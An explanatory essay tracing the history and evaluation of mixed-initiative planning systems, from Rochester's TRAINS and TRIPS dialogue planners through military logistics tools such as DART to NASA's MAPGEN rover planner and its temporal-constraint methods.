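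The students completed 73 of the 80 sessions. With speech, they took 68% of the time they took with the keyboard, and their plans were of similar quality, even though the recogniser got only about 75% of words right. Its error rate was 30%, slightly higher than this suggests, probably because the rate also counts words the recogniser inserted, as Allen, Miller and colleagues specify in *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*. For the last problem, 12 of the 16 students chose speech. One of the four who chose the keyboard thought it would be quicker for him, although he had solved his spoken problems 19% faster than his typed ones.

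All seven failures happened in spoken sessions. Each student used speech for two of the first four problems, and 12 used it for the fifth, so there were 44 spoken sessions and 36 typed ones. About one in six spoken sessions failed. Speech was faster but less reliable, which the headline figures do not show.

In three of the seven failed sessions, the student misread what the program had done and stopped too early. In the other four, the program proposed an inefficient route and misheard the student's rejection as approval. It then treated each attempt to improve the route as a request to extend it, until the route ran past its destination. The policy of offering straw plans therefore depends on recognizing rejections correctly, because mishearing one can leave the user worse off than asking a question would have.

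The trial could not show whether mixed initiative helps people plan, because it did not compare the system with a version that only followed instructions, or with students planning on the map without the program. It also did not compare offering a straw plan with asking first. Still, it was remarkable for the time that beginners could complete even a small planning task by talking to a computer after a few minutes' introduction.

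Allen and colleagues had switched between speech and keyboard mainly to vary the number of errors, since typing produced errors in only about 5% of words. They concluded only that their methods made speech workable in such tasks even with many errors. They also acknowledged that the system's success might come from algorithms specific to train routes and might provide little evidence about their general theory of dialogue. *A task-based evaluation of the TRAINS-95 dialogue system* (Sikorski and Allen, 1997) developed this way of testing further. It proposed judging any technique in a dialogue system by its effect on the time taken and the quality of the plan, and used this approach to study how word recognition accuracy affects performance.

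### Changing a finished plan

TRAINS-96 added realistic distances and travel times and made routes easier to modify. In October 1996, Ferguson, Allen and colleagues described it in *The Design and Implementation of the TRAINS-96 System* as more robust than its predecessor and, they believed, better at helping users. They expected experiments to show these improvements. The following month, the group tested it with 16 new participants, mostly undergraduates.

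Stent and Allen (1997), in *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, reused the five TRAINS-95 problems. They treated each person's first session as practice, because TRAINS-95 users had become faster as they went along. Of the remaining 64 sessions, participants failed to meet the goals in 17, and the system crashed in five others. The failure rate was higher than in the earlier trial, although the two are not directly comparable. The researchers had asked the new participants to avoid the keyboard and mouse unless the system really did not understand them.

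In seven of the 17 failures, the participant met all the goals and then lost at least one of them while trying to change a route. In four, the participant wrongly believed the plan was complete, and in the remaining six, the participant never completed a plan. Even participants who succeeded spent a lot of time on changes. One completed a problem in two minutes and spent almost seven more trying to modify a single route. Stent and Allen called the difficulty of modifying routes the "one very clear result" of the evaluation.

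A bug that Stent and Allen later fixed caused some of the trouble, and speech recognition errors caused more. Sometimes a participant tried to change a route that was no longer under discussion, without a word such as "now" or "instead" to signal the change of subject. But Stent and Allen attributed most of the trouble to the modules that managed the conversation and the plan. A participant might ask for a change in five or six different ways, and the program would reject each one.

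The participants' comments help explain the problem. Several wanted to go back to a route they had set earlier and cancel or change it. One suggested that the system should ask whether to lock a route, so that later requests could not alter it by accident. The four-step model encourages this difficulty because the conversation moves to a new goal once the user accepts a solution, and the model has no step for reopening an old one. A user can easily say which route she means, but the program had to recognise that she had changed the subject. Pointing at the route on the map might have avoided the ambiguity, but the trial could not test this because participants were discouraged from using the mouse.

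Stent and Allen had set out to test two other features, a module that pieced together fragments of misheard sentences and a display that showed users the words the system had recognised. Participants tended to finish faster with the repair module and, less clearly, without the display, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that a proper test would need at least 100 people. The display did seem to affect what users blamed for their difficulties. Those who could see the recognised words rated speech errors as a more important cause, averaging 6.1 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.0 for those who could not. Showing users a program's mistakes may lower their opinion of it without making it any worse, though Stent and Allen reported no statistical test of the difference in ratings.

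Stent and Allen left a sixth problem, which was closer to real planning, out of their main results. The user had seven trains and had to get as many as possible to Scranton, with no route longer than 25 hours and no section of track used twice. The best possible answer was five trains. Only two of the 16 participants produced a plan that met every constraint, and Stent and Allen attributed their success to luck. The map showed the routes, but participants had to ask the system whether a route met the 25-hour limit. Very few asked how long any route was or how much time it would take, although "How far is that route?" was among the sentences they had practised. Some had tried questions in earlier sessions, had not been understood, and had given up on them. Stent and Allen thought most had not read the instructions carefully enough.

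### TRIPS and the hurricane

TRIPS, the group's next system, handled harder problems. The University of Rochester's *A Comparison of TRAINS and TRIPS* explains that TRAINS only routed trains between cities, while TRIPS planned the delivery of cargo by a variety of vehicles. In the hurricane scenario, the manager must evacuate the island, called Pacifica, using vehicles with different capabilities. The manager may also have to stay within limits on time or cost and allow for the weather.

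Ferguson and Allen (1999) describe TRIPS as a system with three layers. The top layer handled speech, typing and the map, and turned each input into a description of what the user was doing, such as making a request. The middle layer ran the conversation and kept track of the problem. One of its modules, the Problem-Solving Manager, used the state of the plan to interpret remarks. If the user said "send the truck to Delta" when there were two trucks and one was already at Delta, the module might infer that the user meant the other.

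The bottom layer consisted of specialists, which the Problem-Solving Manager called on when it needed them:

- a planner that reasoned about actions over time
- a router
- a scheduler
- a knowledge base that recorded facts and when they held
- a fast simulator that looked for problems with the planned activities

This design showed the group where conventional planning algorithms belong in such a system, a question that had puzzled them since TRAINS-95. These algorithms need a well-specified problem, which a manager rarely has at the start. In TRIPS, the conversation could produce a small, well-specified problem, such as finding a route for one truck, and the system could pass it to a specialized solver. The solver had to be fast, but its answers did not have to be perfect.

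Ferguson and Allen reported that TRIPS did more important things than plan from scratch. Users added goals and discovered constraints as they went along, and even one who knew exactly what she wanted would probably wait too long for a complete answer. In either case, the best a system could do was offer an approximate solution that it and the user could improve together. They therefore made the TRIPS planner incomplete (it could fail to find a plan even when one existed) so that it could flexibly accept guidance and build a plan in stages.

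The simulator was for evaluating and comparing options, the largest category in the recorded conversations. A manager choosing between two ways of clearing a town needs to know what would happen under each, such as whether the last vehicle would get out before the storm. The designers wanted the simulator to detect problems like this, help repair them, monitor the plan as people carried it out, and produce pictures to help the manager judge it. The system would also have to remember options the user had set aside. Ferguson and colleagues had planned for this in 1996 by proposing a layer that kept a history of earlier stages of the problem, so that users could undo a decision or discuss how they had reached it.

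Ferguson and Allen wrote that the person and TRIPS together could solve harder problems faster than either could alone, but they gave no measurements to support this. They encouraged visitors at demonstrations to try the system with little guidance. They also built tools for controlled experiments, including repeatable scenarios and real-time session replay, but their 1999 description reports no experimental results. The evidence for TRIPS is therefore weaker than for TRAINS-95 and TRAINS-96, even though TRIPS could do far more. The evidence shows that people could build such a system and operate it in public, but not how well its users planned.

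### From making plans to carrying them out

TRAINS-93, one of the group's earlier programs, both made plans and carried them out in a simulated railway. It sent instructions to simulated train drivers and factory managers and interpreted their reports. Messages could get lost and actions could have unexpected results, and when something went wrong, the system worked with the user to repair the plan. Traum and colleagues proposed judging whether the system had understood its user by whether it carried out the plan as the user expected. They considered this test slightly too strict, because users do not always express their expectations properly.

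TRAINS-95 had no module for carrying out a plan. Its designers wanted a system that newcomers could use in close to real time, so they chose the simplest task that still required a person and a computer to work together. This made a trial with beginners possible, but the trial ended once the routes were on the map, so it didn't test whether the plans would have worked.

By 2006, Ferguson and Allen had decided that this separation was a mistake. They wrote that collaborative planning was interesting in its own right, but that plans only solve a user's problem when someone executes them. Execution usually needs collaboration too, and so does repairing a plan that has gone wrong. Each stage also gives the system a chance to learn about the task, the user and how the user likes to work. They concluded that it is very difficult even to construct realistic, effective plans with a user unless the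 system has an integrated view of how people reason about and use plans.

Their office assistant, which helped with purchases such as a projector, put this into practice. It had explicit models of planning, carrying out and learning a task, and could pursue each of these as a goal together with the user. It used these models to guide its own behavior and anticipate the user's. If the user was teaching it a task, it expected her to show it the next step or say that there were no more. If they were planning, it expected either of them to add an action that met an outstanding requirement, or a constraint that resolved a conflict.

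The assistant could also work with incomplete knowledge of a task. For example, it might have learned that buying a computer involves choosing a model, finding the best price and completing a requisition form, but not the order of these steps. A classical planner would reject this definition as incomplete. The assistant could represent it, detect that something was missing between two steps and use the information it had.

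Ferguson and Allen had implemented everything their projector example required, although parts of the prototype lagged behind the latest version of the theory. They did not report a trial with users. They base their case for joining planning to execution on their experience building these systems since the early 1990s, and on how often their plans needed unforeseen changes.

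## Military logistics planners in exercises and service

The Rochester group did much of its work on TRAINS under a contract with Rome Laboratory, a US Air Force research centre (Allen, Schubert and Ferguson, 1997, *Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction*). TRAINS dealt with routing a few trains, but the laboratory was interested in the much larger problem of moving an army and its supplies overseas at short notice. Planning software for this problem was eventually used in exercises, in a war and in running an airlift, but the evidence for what it achieved there is weaker than its reputation suggests.

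### The Planning Initiative

In 1989, Rome Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (called ARPA for part of this period), began the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, put its funding at about $66 million over three phases ending in 1998. The initiative brought researchers from universities, companies and government agencies together with military operations staff. Participants included the technology company BBN, the research institute SRI International, Carnegie Mellon University, and the University of Edinburgh, where Austin Tate worked on O-Plan.

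The programme worked mainly on crisis action planning. When a crisis breaks out abroad, staff officers have to choose which units to send and find ships, aircraft, ports and airfields for them. They also have to decide the order, since a field hospital can't work until its generators arrive. Requirements change while the officers are planning, and one late change can leave two ships assigned to the same berth.

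Tate describes how results moved from research into use. Groups tried out their technology together in "integration experiments", the more mature results went into "integrated feasibility demonstrations", and some of these led to fielded applications. A claim about one of these systems is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which stage it refers to, because a demonstration shows that software can handle a scenario its developers chose, but not that officers rely on it.

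Two researchers involved in this work, Mark Burstein of BBN and Drew McDermott of Yale, published a list in 1996 of the problems to solve before people and programs could plan together well. The list covers:

- control of the search: whether the person or the program chooses which options to explore next
- shared representations: a form for the plan that both can read and change
- revision: how to alter part of a plan while keeping the rest intact
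- uncertainty: how to plan when, for example, nobody knows whether a port will be open
- learning: how a program can improve with experience
- communication and coordination among several people and programs working on the same plan

Nothing in this research agenda is specific to armies. SRI's researchers worked on search control and shared representations, and Carnegie Mellon's airlift tools dealt mostly with revision.

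### Giving a planner advice

Many of the Initiative's planners, including SRI's SIPE-2 and Edinburgh's O-Plan, were hierarchical. A hierarchical planner starts with a large task and a library of methods written by people who know the work. It picks a method to split the task into smaller ones, and repeats this until only actions that someone can carry out directly remain. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a history of DARPA-supported research, explain that this saves effort because the planner does not have to rediscover what the experts already know.

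O-Plan let both the user and the program make decisions about a plan, while a separate layer checked constraints. That layer reported inconsistencies but made no decisions, so the user could more easily see who was changing what. Drabble and Tate presented the design as a framework for experiments and included a demonstration.

In 1996, Karen Myers of SRI described how a user could steer a hierarchical planner by giving it advice. Suppose an officer has to get a field hospital from a depot to a town on an island within 48 hours. The planner's library has two methods. Flying the hospital there takes 6 hours, including the drive at each end, and the ferry takes 17. Either way, she needs a haulier. North's trucks are free now, and South's will be free in 24 hours. The fastest plan is to fly and use North's trucks, but she wants to keep the airfield clear for casualties, and she knows that North's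 drivers have been up all night.

She can give two kinds of advice. Method advice restricts how the planner carries out a task, such as "use the ferry for the hospital". Role advice restricts who or what fills a role, such as "don't use North as the haulier for the hospital". The planner then works as follows:

1. It takes the task "deliver the hospital" and finds both methods in its library.
2. The method advice rules out flying, so it drops that method without exploring any of the plans that use it.
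3. It splits the ferry method into a drive, a crossing and another drive, and finds that the drives need a haulier.
4. The role advice rules out North, which leaves South.
5. It works out the times. South collects the hospital at hour 24 and delivers it at hour 41, within the deadline.

The officer made two decisions and left the rest to the planner. She didn't have to explain her reasons, which the planner could not represent. Because her advice covered only the hospital, the planner could still send blankets by air with North.

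If the deadline were 36 hours, no plan could follow both pieces of advice, because the ferry with North would take 17 hours and flying with South would take 30. She would have to drop one. SRI's later system PASSAT (Myers, Tyson and colleagues 2002) allowed for this. Users planning special operations could ask, for instance, for no more than three landing zones. PASSAT monitored the plan as it developed, warned the user when a step would violate the advice and added the conflict to a list of issues to resolve. The user could then drop the advice. Advice is therefore weaker than a constraint, because the user can drop it, but stronger than a preference, because the program acts on it until then.

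The officer can give advice only in terms the planner already represents. For example, she cannot tell it to avoid the coast road if nobody recorded which routes use that road. But she can add a restriction on the spot without rewriting the library. MAPGEN users later wanted to guide their planner in much the same way.

### Sketching a plan

A user who already had a few pieces of a plan in mind could write them down in PASSAT as a sketch, and the system helped her turn it into a complete plan. Myers and other SRI researchers developed this technique further in a 2003 paper.

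Suppose the officer writes only "evening ferry" and "set up in the school". The system has to do three things with this:

1. **Match the sketch to templates.** Only the ferry method contains a crossing, so the first step must belong to a delivery by ferry. The second fits a template for opening a field hospital.
2. **Complete the plan.** The ferry template also needs a haulier and a drive at each end, and the template for opening a hospital needs a power supply. The system adds these steps and looks for trucks and a generator.
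3. **Check the rules.** The evening ferry leaves in ten hours, but the harbour requires twelve hours' notice for heavy vehicles. The system flags the conflict.

The officer might choose the morning ferry instead, or she might keep the evening one because the harbour master has agreed by phone to make an exception. An ordinary planner would never produce the second plan, because its model contains the twelve-hour rule but not the exception.

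Sketching reverses the roles in TRAINS-95, where the program proposed a provisional route and the person criticised it. But a short sketch may fit several templates. If the officer had written only "set up in the school", the system could not have told whether she wanted to fly or sail, and would have had to ask or guess.

Advice and sketching are both sensible ways for users to tell the planner things it doesn't know, but that doesn't show that officers plan faster or better with them. In 2005, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens complained that researchers still evaluated mixed-initiative systems in an ad hoc way, and wanted designers to get beyond "I think this will be useful".

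### DART in the Gulf

The Initiative's most famous product, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), did something simpler. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving forces to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. According to Hedberg (2002), DART grew out of an idea by Ted Kral, a program manager at BBN, for a system to help people plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe.

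According to Fikes and Garvey, DART evaluated plans that people had written. The slow part was validation, or checking whether a transport plan is feasible. For example, staff had to check whether there were enough aircraft on a given day, or whether a unit would reach the port before its ship left. DART combined a database with expert analysis routines to make these checks. Staff routinely finished them within hours using DART, compared with four days previously.

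Faster checks let planners try more versions of a plan. If each check takes four days, an officer with twelve days to prepare can test three versions, and she may hesitate to change anything after the second. If a check takes an afternoon, she can try an idea, see what goes wrong and try another. People using DART still wrote the plans and decided what to change, so the system had little initiative.

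Unlike TRAINS and PASSAT, DART was used by working staff in a real war. But the figure of four days comes from DARPA, which funded the research. Fikes and Garvey repeat it from a 2015 DARPA publication without saying who timed the checks or how many were timed. The drop from days to hours is large enough that careful timing would probably not reverse it, but it measures only one step of the work. It doesn't show whether the plans were better or whether troops arrived sooner.

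Other accounts make broader claims for DART. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* described it as a program developed to schedule the transport of all American personnel and materials from Europe to Saudi Arabia, and credited it with solving a "logistical nightmare". Fikes and Garvey's description is narrower and more precise about what the software did.

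### Did DART repay thirty years of research?

Writers on AI have often repeated that DART saved enough money to pay back everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. The claim changed as it passed from one writer to the next:

| Source | What DART is supposed to have repaid | How the writer puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1994 | ARPA's AI research funding over 30 years | "reportedly" |
| Tate, 1996 | All US government investment in AI and knowledge-based systems over 30 years | As a finding of the Commerce Department |
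| Hedberg, 2002 | All of DARPA's AI investment over 30 years, within "a few months" | According to Victor Reis, director of DARPA |

The Commerce Department's version is the earliest of these in print. Charles (1995), in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*, dates its release to August 1994. The department used the word "reportedly" because it was repeating someone else's claim, and its summary gives no figure for the savings. Tate cited the department but left out "reportedly" and extended the claim from one agency to the whole government.

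Reis is a likely source of the claim that Hedberg attributes to him, since he ran DARPA during the war. He left the post in November 1991, so if he made the claim as director, he made it within about nine months of the end of the fighting. In a long interview that DARPA (2007) recorded about his time there, Reis did not mention DART. Asked about the Gulf War, he talked about a computer simulation of a tank battle and about infrared beacons that his staff designed and delivered in ten days to stop American forces firing on their own vehicles. His silence does not prove that he never made the claim, since he was recalling events from sixteen years earlier and said that information technology was the field he had known least about, but it would be strange to forget such an achievement.

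The Commerce Department estimated that the Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994. Not all of this was ARPA's money, but in 1983 DARPA had also committed $1 billion, over a planned ten years, to a single programme aimed at machine intelligence. To repay thirty years of spending, DART would have had to save at least several hundred million dollars in a few months, mainly by speeding up the checking of plans.

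This is possible, since moving an army is so expensive that avoiding some wasted voyages could save a great deal. But calculating the savings requires an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, and none of these writers gives one. The claim is best treated as a sponsor's assertion. Even Fikes and Garvey, who are sympathetic to DARPA, wrote in 2020 only of "significant savings". A more modest claim, that DART repaid the $66 million for the Planning Initiative itself, would be easier to believe, but it would need the same estimate.

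### Scheduling the airlift

The Air Mobility Command runs the US Air Force's transport and refuelling aircraft. Its planning system, CAMPS, had two scheduling tools for different groups of users, according to *The Airlift Domain*, a description on the University of Rochester's website. The Mission Planner scheduled flights to deliver cargo by its due dates. The Barrel Allocator, which Carnegie Mellon and BBN built together, was for "barrelmasters", the officers who assign aircraft and crews to missions.

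According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling*, barrelmasters routinely missed chances to use aircraft better because of the size of the problem and the time pressure. In *Optimizing for Change*, Kramer and Smith (2002) argued that even an optimal solution is of little use if its users cannot understand it, and they designed their scheduling tool to limit how much changed at once.

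When an urgent mission arrived and all transport aircraft were already committed, the Barrel Allocator could reopen part of the schedule and fit the mission in with as little change as possible, an example of minimal perturbation. A new schedule built from scratch might use the aircraft most efficiently, but it could disrupt missions that crews had already prepared for. The Barrel Allocator could also merge missions to reduce the time aircraft spent flying empty.

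Becker and Smith (2000) explain in *Mixed-Initiative Resource Management* that if the sixth mission could not fit, the tool could generate and compare several ways of relaxing the constraints. On Thursday, for example, the barrelmaster might be able to delay a training flight by a day or borrow an aircraft from another unit. The tool could work out the consequences of each choice, but she might know that the training flight is the crew's last chance to qualify before a deployment. Fikes and Garvey say that users could also change constraints themselves to see what happened, which helped them learn what the tool could do and when to trust it.

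The tool's developers kept postponing its entry into service. They installed it at the command's control centre for testing and planned operational use for August 1999, but Becker and Smith later expected it in early 2000. Smith, Becker and Kramer (2004), in *Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources*, say that it joined CAMPS as an experimental module in September 2000, that a module for refuelling aircraft was due in May 2003, and that the technology was still moving into operational use. Wilkins, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling*, still described a scheduling tool at the same control centre, apparently from the same line of work, as "transitioning into operational use". Fikes and Garvey write simply that the command used the Barrel Allocator, which is compatible with these accounts but leaves out the years of testing and gradual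 adoption.

Wilkins and colleagues worked on problems that arise once aircraft are flying. Flight managers were responsible for individual missions, had too much data to monitor, and tended to fix a problem on one flight in ways that caused trouble on others. The researchers' prototype, the Flight Manager Assistant, combined a monitor that alerted managers to problems with a scheduler that showed how a fix would affect other missions. It addressed the gap between planning and execution, which had also been a problem for Ferguson and Allen.

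Speed was still a selling point in 2024, when the Air Mobility Command was trying a newer airlift planning tool called ARTIV. Breaking Defense (2024) quoted a claim that a run took five to ten minutes. ARTIV's makers deliberately avoided great numerical precision, which would take longer to compute and which real operations never match.

### From demonstrations to daily use

Some of the most widely used tools did relatively little planning themselves. The Air Campaign Planning Tool (ACPT) took officers through the steps of writing a plan, tied each step to an objective and pointed out missing parts. SOFTools, for special operations, let users lay out a mission on a timeline, combine it with other teams' plans and remove conflicts. In AALPS, an older load planner used by the Army and Air Force, users placed icons of trucks and helicopters in an on-screen aircraft hold, and the program used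 each item's shape and weight to keep the aircraft balanced.

| System | Furthest stage | Reported result | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Plan's mixed-initiative features | Demonstration | A user could take part in the planner's work | Shown by its developers |
| Flight Manager Assistant | Prototype | None from service | None |
| ACPT | Exercises in Korea and Europe, then planning patrols of no-fly zones | No figures | None |
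| DART | Use in the Gulf War | Feasibility checks took hours instead of four days | Asserted by DARPA, its sponsor |
| AALPS | Military use | Load planning took about an hour instead of a week | Asserted by the Commerce Department |
| SOFTools | Active use for several years | Planning took a quarter of the time | Measured in studies that Fikes and Garvey mention without details |
| Barrel Allocator | Testing, then gradual adoption | No figures from service | None |
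| ARTIV | Trial | A run took five to ten minutes | An estimate quoted in the press |

Nearly every figure in the table measures time saved. Time matters in a crisis, and Fikes and Garvey note that special-operations teams could spend the time saved on rehearsal and critical decisions. But a plan made quickly can still be bad, and none of these figures measures quality. The small trial of TRAINS-95, despite its limits, measured both how long students took and how good their routes were.

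Whether a tool entered service also depended on factors unrelated to planning. In 1996, DARPA started a programme to let air commanders respond to new missions in hours or minutes instead of days. Demonstrations suggested this was feasible, but most of the results never reached the Air Force because adapting or replacing its existing software would have been too costly and risky. Improved versions of ACPT and the Barrel Allocator were the exceptions. Its successor, JAGUAR, began in 2003 and also failed to reach Air Force operations, for similar reasons, but later programmes adopted its way of representing plans.

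As late as 2005, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that few successful mixed-initiative planning systems had reached the field. They thought researchers still had to work out which parts of a complex task such a system would help with most. According to Fikes and Garvey, the Initiative's technology closest to deployment was for scheduling, which assigns aircraft, crews and times to missions that already exist.

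## How MAPGEN planned a rover's day

MAPGEN, short for Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator, was one of the few mixed-initiative planners that people used every day for real work. NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, in *MAPGEN*, call it the first AI-based planning tool to help operate a rover on another planet. Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues (2004), in *Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe it as "mission-critical", meaning that the ground team depended on it for the day's work.

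### One plan per Martian day

Each rover ran on solar power and a battery. It carried cameras and an infrared spectrometer on a mast, and an arm with instruments for examining rocks up close. The computer drew so much power that the team had to ration its use. The rover could communicate with Earth only at certain times, which depended on its landing site, the schedule of NASA's large antennas and the orbits of relay satellites.

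The mission aimed to send each rover a new plan every Martian day, or sol, which lasts 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds. The ground team wanted to start from the latest data, so it waited until the rover had reported at the end of one sol and had to finish before the rover needed its instructions for the next. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues (2003), in *MAPGEN Planner*, written before the landings, put the time available at about 14 hours. Bresina and colleagues later gave 19.5 hours as the figure for the main mission. In that time the team had to do the following:

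1. Engineers and scientists analysed the data to find out what state the rover was in and what lay around it.
2. The scientists chose observations for the next sol, guided by a longer-term plan.
3. The team merged these requests with engineering needs, such as testing how an actuator's heater warmed up.
4. The Tactical Activity Planner (TAP), the member of the operations team responsible for the day's activity plan, used MAPGEN to turn the merged list into a detailed schedule.
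5. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the schedule at an approval meeting, where the TAP had to defend it.
6. Engineers turned the approved plan into low-level commands, tested them and sent them to the rover.

The mission encouraged the scientists to request more than the rover could do, because at step 2 nobody knew exactly how much energy or time the requests would take, and requesting too little would waste part of the sol.

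The software broke each request into steps. A single panorama involves turning on the computer, warming the camera, pointing the mast and taking many pictures. A complete plan held hundreds of these low-level activities, and sometimes more than a thousand. Flight rules, which protect the rover, limited how the activities could overlap. For instance, the rover must not move its arm while it is driving.

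### Joining an editor to a planner

Engineers at JPL already used APGEN, a well-established program for editing plans by hand and finding broken rules. The mission required MAPGEN's developers to keep APGEN as the front end, so they had to add a planner to a program that wasn't designed for one.

APGEN stored a list of activities, each with a fixed time, and displayed them for editing. It could break an activity into smaller ones and step through a plan to calculate quantities such as power use. It then highlighted any violations, and the user moved activities around until no violations remained. APGEN could not work out which changes would fix a violation, because its database had no way to record that one activity must follow another.

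EUROPA, a system from Ames, did the planning. It describes a plan as variables connected by constraints. In APGEN, a camera heater might be on from 8:00 to 8:25. EUROPA would represent this with variables for the start time, end time, state and duration, and constraints that set the start to 8:00, the state to "on" and the duration to 25 minutes. If someone removes the constraint on the start time, the heater still has to run for 25 minutes, but EUROPA can look for a better start time.

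APGEN and EUROPA kept separate databases, and a synchroniser copied changes between them. When the TAP dragged an activity in APGEN, EUROPA's version of the plan changed to match, and when EUROPA scheduled an activity, it appeared on her screen. Another component handled reasoning specific to the rovers.

Scientists imposed new constraints every day, but APGEN's interface had no convenient way to enter them. The developers therefore built a separate program, the Constraint Editor, in which users could view the activities and add, change or delete the timing constraints between them before passing the result to MAPGEN. NASA also had to train scientists who were used to sequencing activities by hand to express their needs as constraints.

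### Where the constraints came from

Some of the constraints in a plan applied on every sol and came from the model, a permanent description of the rover that the developers had written in advance. The model required the computer to be on during a drive and a camera to be warm before it took a picture. It also contained the flight rules about which activities must not overlap, and it linked each large activity to the smaller ones that made it up.

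Other constraints came from the day's science. Bresina and colleagues give the example of several measurements of atmospheric haze that had to be at least 30 minutes apart to be useful. Ai-Chang and colleagues mention a drive to a particular rock that the rover had to finish by 13:30. Nobody could have written these constraints into the model, because they applied to particular activities on a particular sol.

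The planner added the remaining constraints itself. The rule that the arm must not move during a drive does not specify which should come first, so the planner had to choose an order before it could work out any times. Bresina and colleagues call the result an "expedient" constraint, because the planner chose the order for convenience and another might have worked equally well. The TAP must respect flight rules and should consult the scientists before dropping one of their conditions, but she can freely reverse an order that the planner chose arbitrarily.

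### Plans made of ranges

MAPGEN could respond quickly to edits because EUROPA kept a flexible plan, in which start times were ranges instead of fixed values. One plan therefore represented many possible schedules.

Suppose scientists want three images of the sky. The first can't start before 10:00, the last must start by 11:30, and there must be at least 30 minutes between one start and the next. Call the start times a, b and c, in minutes after 10:00. The constraints are:

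- a ≥ 0
- b − a ≥ 30
- c − b ≥ 30
- c ≤ 90

Working forwards, b must be at least 30 and c at least 60. Working backwards from the deadline, b must be at most 60 and a at most 30. So the first image can start between 10:00 and 10:30, the second between 10:30 and 11:00, and the third between 11:00 and 11:30. Researchers use the term "propagation" for working out what each constraint implies for the others.

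The ranges depend on each other. Either the first or the second image could start at 10:30, but not both. If the TAP puts the first at 10:20, propagation narrows the second's start to between 10:50 and 11:00, and the third's to between 11:20 and 11:30.

A set of constraints like this is a simple temporal network. Each variable is a point in time, and each constraint limits the difference between two of them:

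l ≤ y − x ≤ u

Here x and y are points in time, and l and u are the smallest and largest gaps allowed between them. Clock times fit the same pattern if one of the points is a fixed reference such as 10:00.

It is also easy to detect when no schedule exists. Suppose someone now insists that the third image start by 10:50, which means c ≤ 50. The constraints can be rewritten so that each gives an upper limit:

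- 0 − a ≤ 0
- a − b ≤ −30
- b − c ≤ −30
- c − 0 ≤ 50

The left-hand sides add up to 0 because every variable cancels, while the right-hand sides add up to −10. Since 0 is not less than or equal to −10, the four constraints cannot all hold. In a network drawn with an arrow for each upper limit, they form a loop whose total length is negative. A simple temporal network has a solution exactly when it contains no such loop. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can check for negative loops in time at worst proportional to the number of points times the number of constraints.

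This speed depends on every constraint being a simple limit on one gap. A constraint such as "the drive comes before or after the arm movement" is not a simple limit, because it offers two alternatives. Twenty such pairs of activities could have more than a million combinations of orderings, so the planner has to search among them. Once it has chosen an order for every pair, only simple limits remain and it can calculate the ranges directly.

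After full propagation in a simple temporal network, every time within an activity's range belongs to at least one valid schedule. A program can therefore pick any time in the range for one activity, propagate that choice, and do the same for each remaining activity without reaching a dead end.

### Keeping the schedule the user had

APGEN could show only fixed times, so MAPGEN had to pick one schedule from the family to display. It used minimal perturbation, which kept the choice close to the schedule the TAP already had in front of her.

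To do this, the program kept a reference schedule, a list of preferred start times that it updated as the plan evolved. The reference schedule did not have to be valid. For example, suppose two activities, A and B, each last 15 minutes, and the reference schedule starts A at minute 20 and B at minute 30. They overlap by five minutes, which is fine until a new constraint requires B to wait until A has finished. The program then needs valid times that are close to 20 and 30. It can find them with a greedy algorithm, which settles one activity at a time and never goes back:

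1. Propagate all the constraints to get a range for every start time.
2. Take an activity that has no fixed time yet. If its reference time lies within its range, use that. If not, use the nearest end of the range.
3. Propagate this choice to narrow the ranges of the remaining activities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every activity has a time.

If the program starts with A, it finds that minute 20 is allowed and leaves A there. A then ends at minute 35, so B can't start before then. B's reference time is 30, so the program moves it five minutes later to 35, the nearest time allowed.

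The method is fast, but it does not always make the smallest possible change. Suppose a third activity, C, also has a reference time of 30 and must wait for A, but can overlap with B. If the program places A first, A stays at 20 and B and C each move five minutes, to 35. Moving A to 15 instead would have left B and C in place. The order in which the program places activities also affects which ones move. With only A and B, placing B first would keep it at 30 and move A to 15. For a TAP adjusting a plan, a quick answer that moves activities a few extra minutes is probably better than a slower one that moves them slightly less.

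The same idea guided the planner's search. When choosing which of two activities should go first, it preferred the order that kept the plan closest to the reference schedule. Bresina and colleagues hoped this would let users sketch a plan by giving activities rough times and have the program complete it. Unlike a sketch in PASSAT, this one was a rough timetable, which could contain overlaps and gaps.

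### Dragging an activity

The most direct way to change a plan was to drag an activity along the timeline. With APGEN alone, a user could drop it anywhere and find out later that this broke a rule. Ai-Chang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. In MAPGEN, the activity stopped moving when it reached the end of that period.

The developers called this a constrained move. The flexible plan already contained the activity's range, so the program could enforce the limits while the user was dragging. When she let go, it updated any activities that depended on the one she had moved.

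Suppose the plan has an hour's drive at 12:00 and a 20-minute arm movement at 13:10. The planner has put the drive first, and both must finish by 15:00. If the TAP drags the drive to 13:00, it ends at 14:00, and the program pushes the arm movement back to 14:00. She can drag the drive as far as 13:40, which leaves just enough time for the arm movement before 15:00.

But she might want the arm movement first, perhaps because the rock to be examined is where the rover is parked now. A constrained move can't do this, because it preserves the planner's ordering, so the drive would keep pushing the arm movement later however far she dragged it. The developers added the super-move, which temporarily relaxed the planner's ordering choices until the user had finished. She can then put the drive at 14:00 and leave the arm movement at 13:10. The flight rule still holds, because the two don't overlap.

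The super-move depended on EUROPA's record of where each constraint came from. Without that record, the program could not have identified "drive before arm movement" as the constraint to relax.

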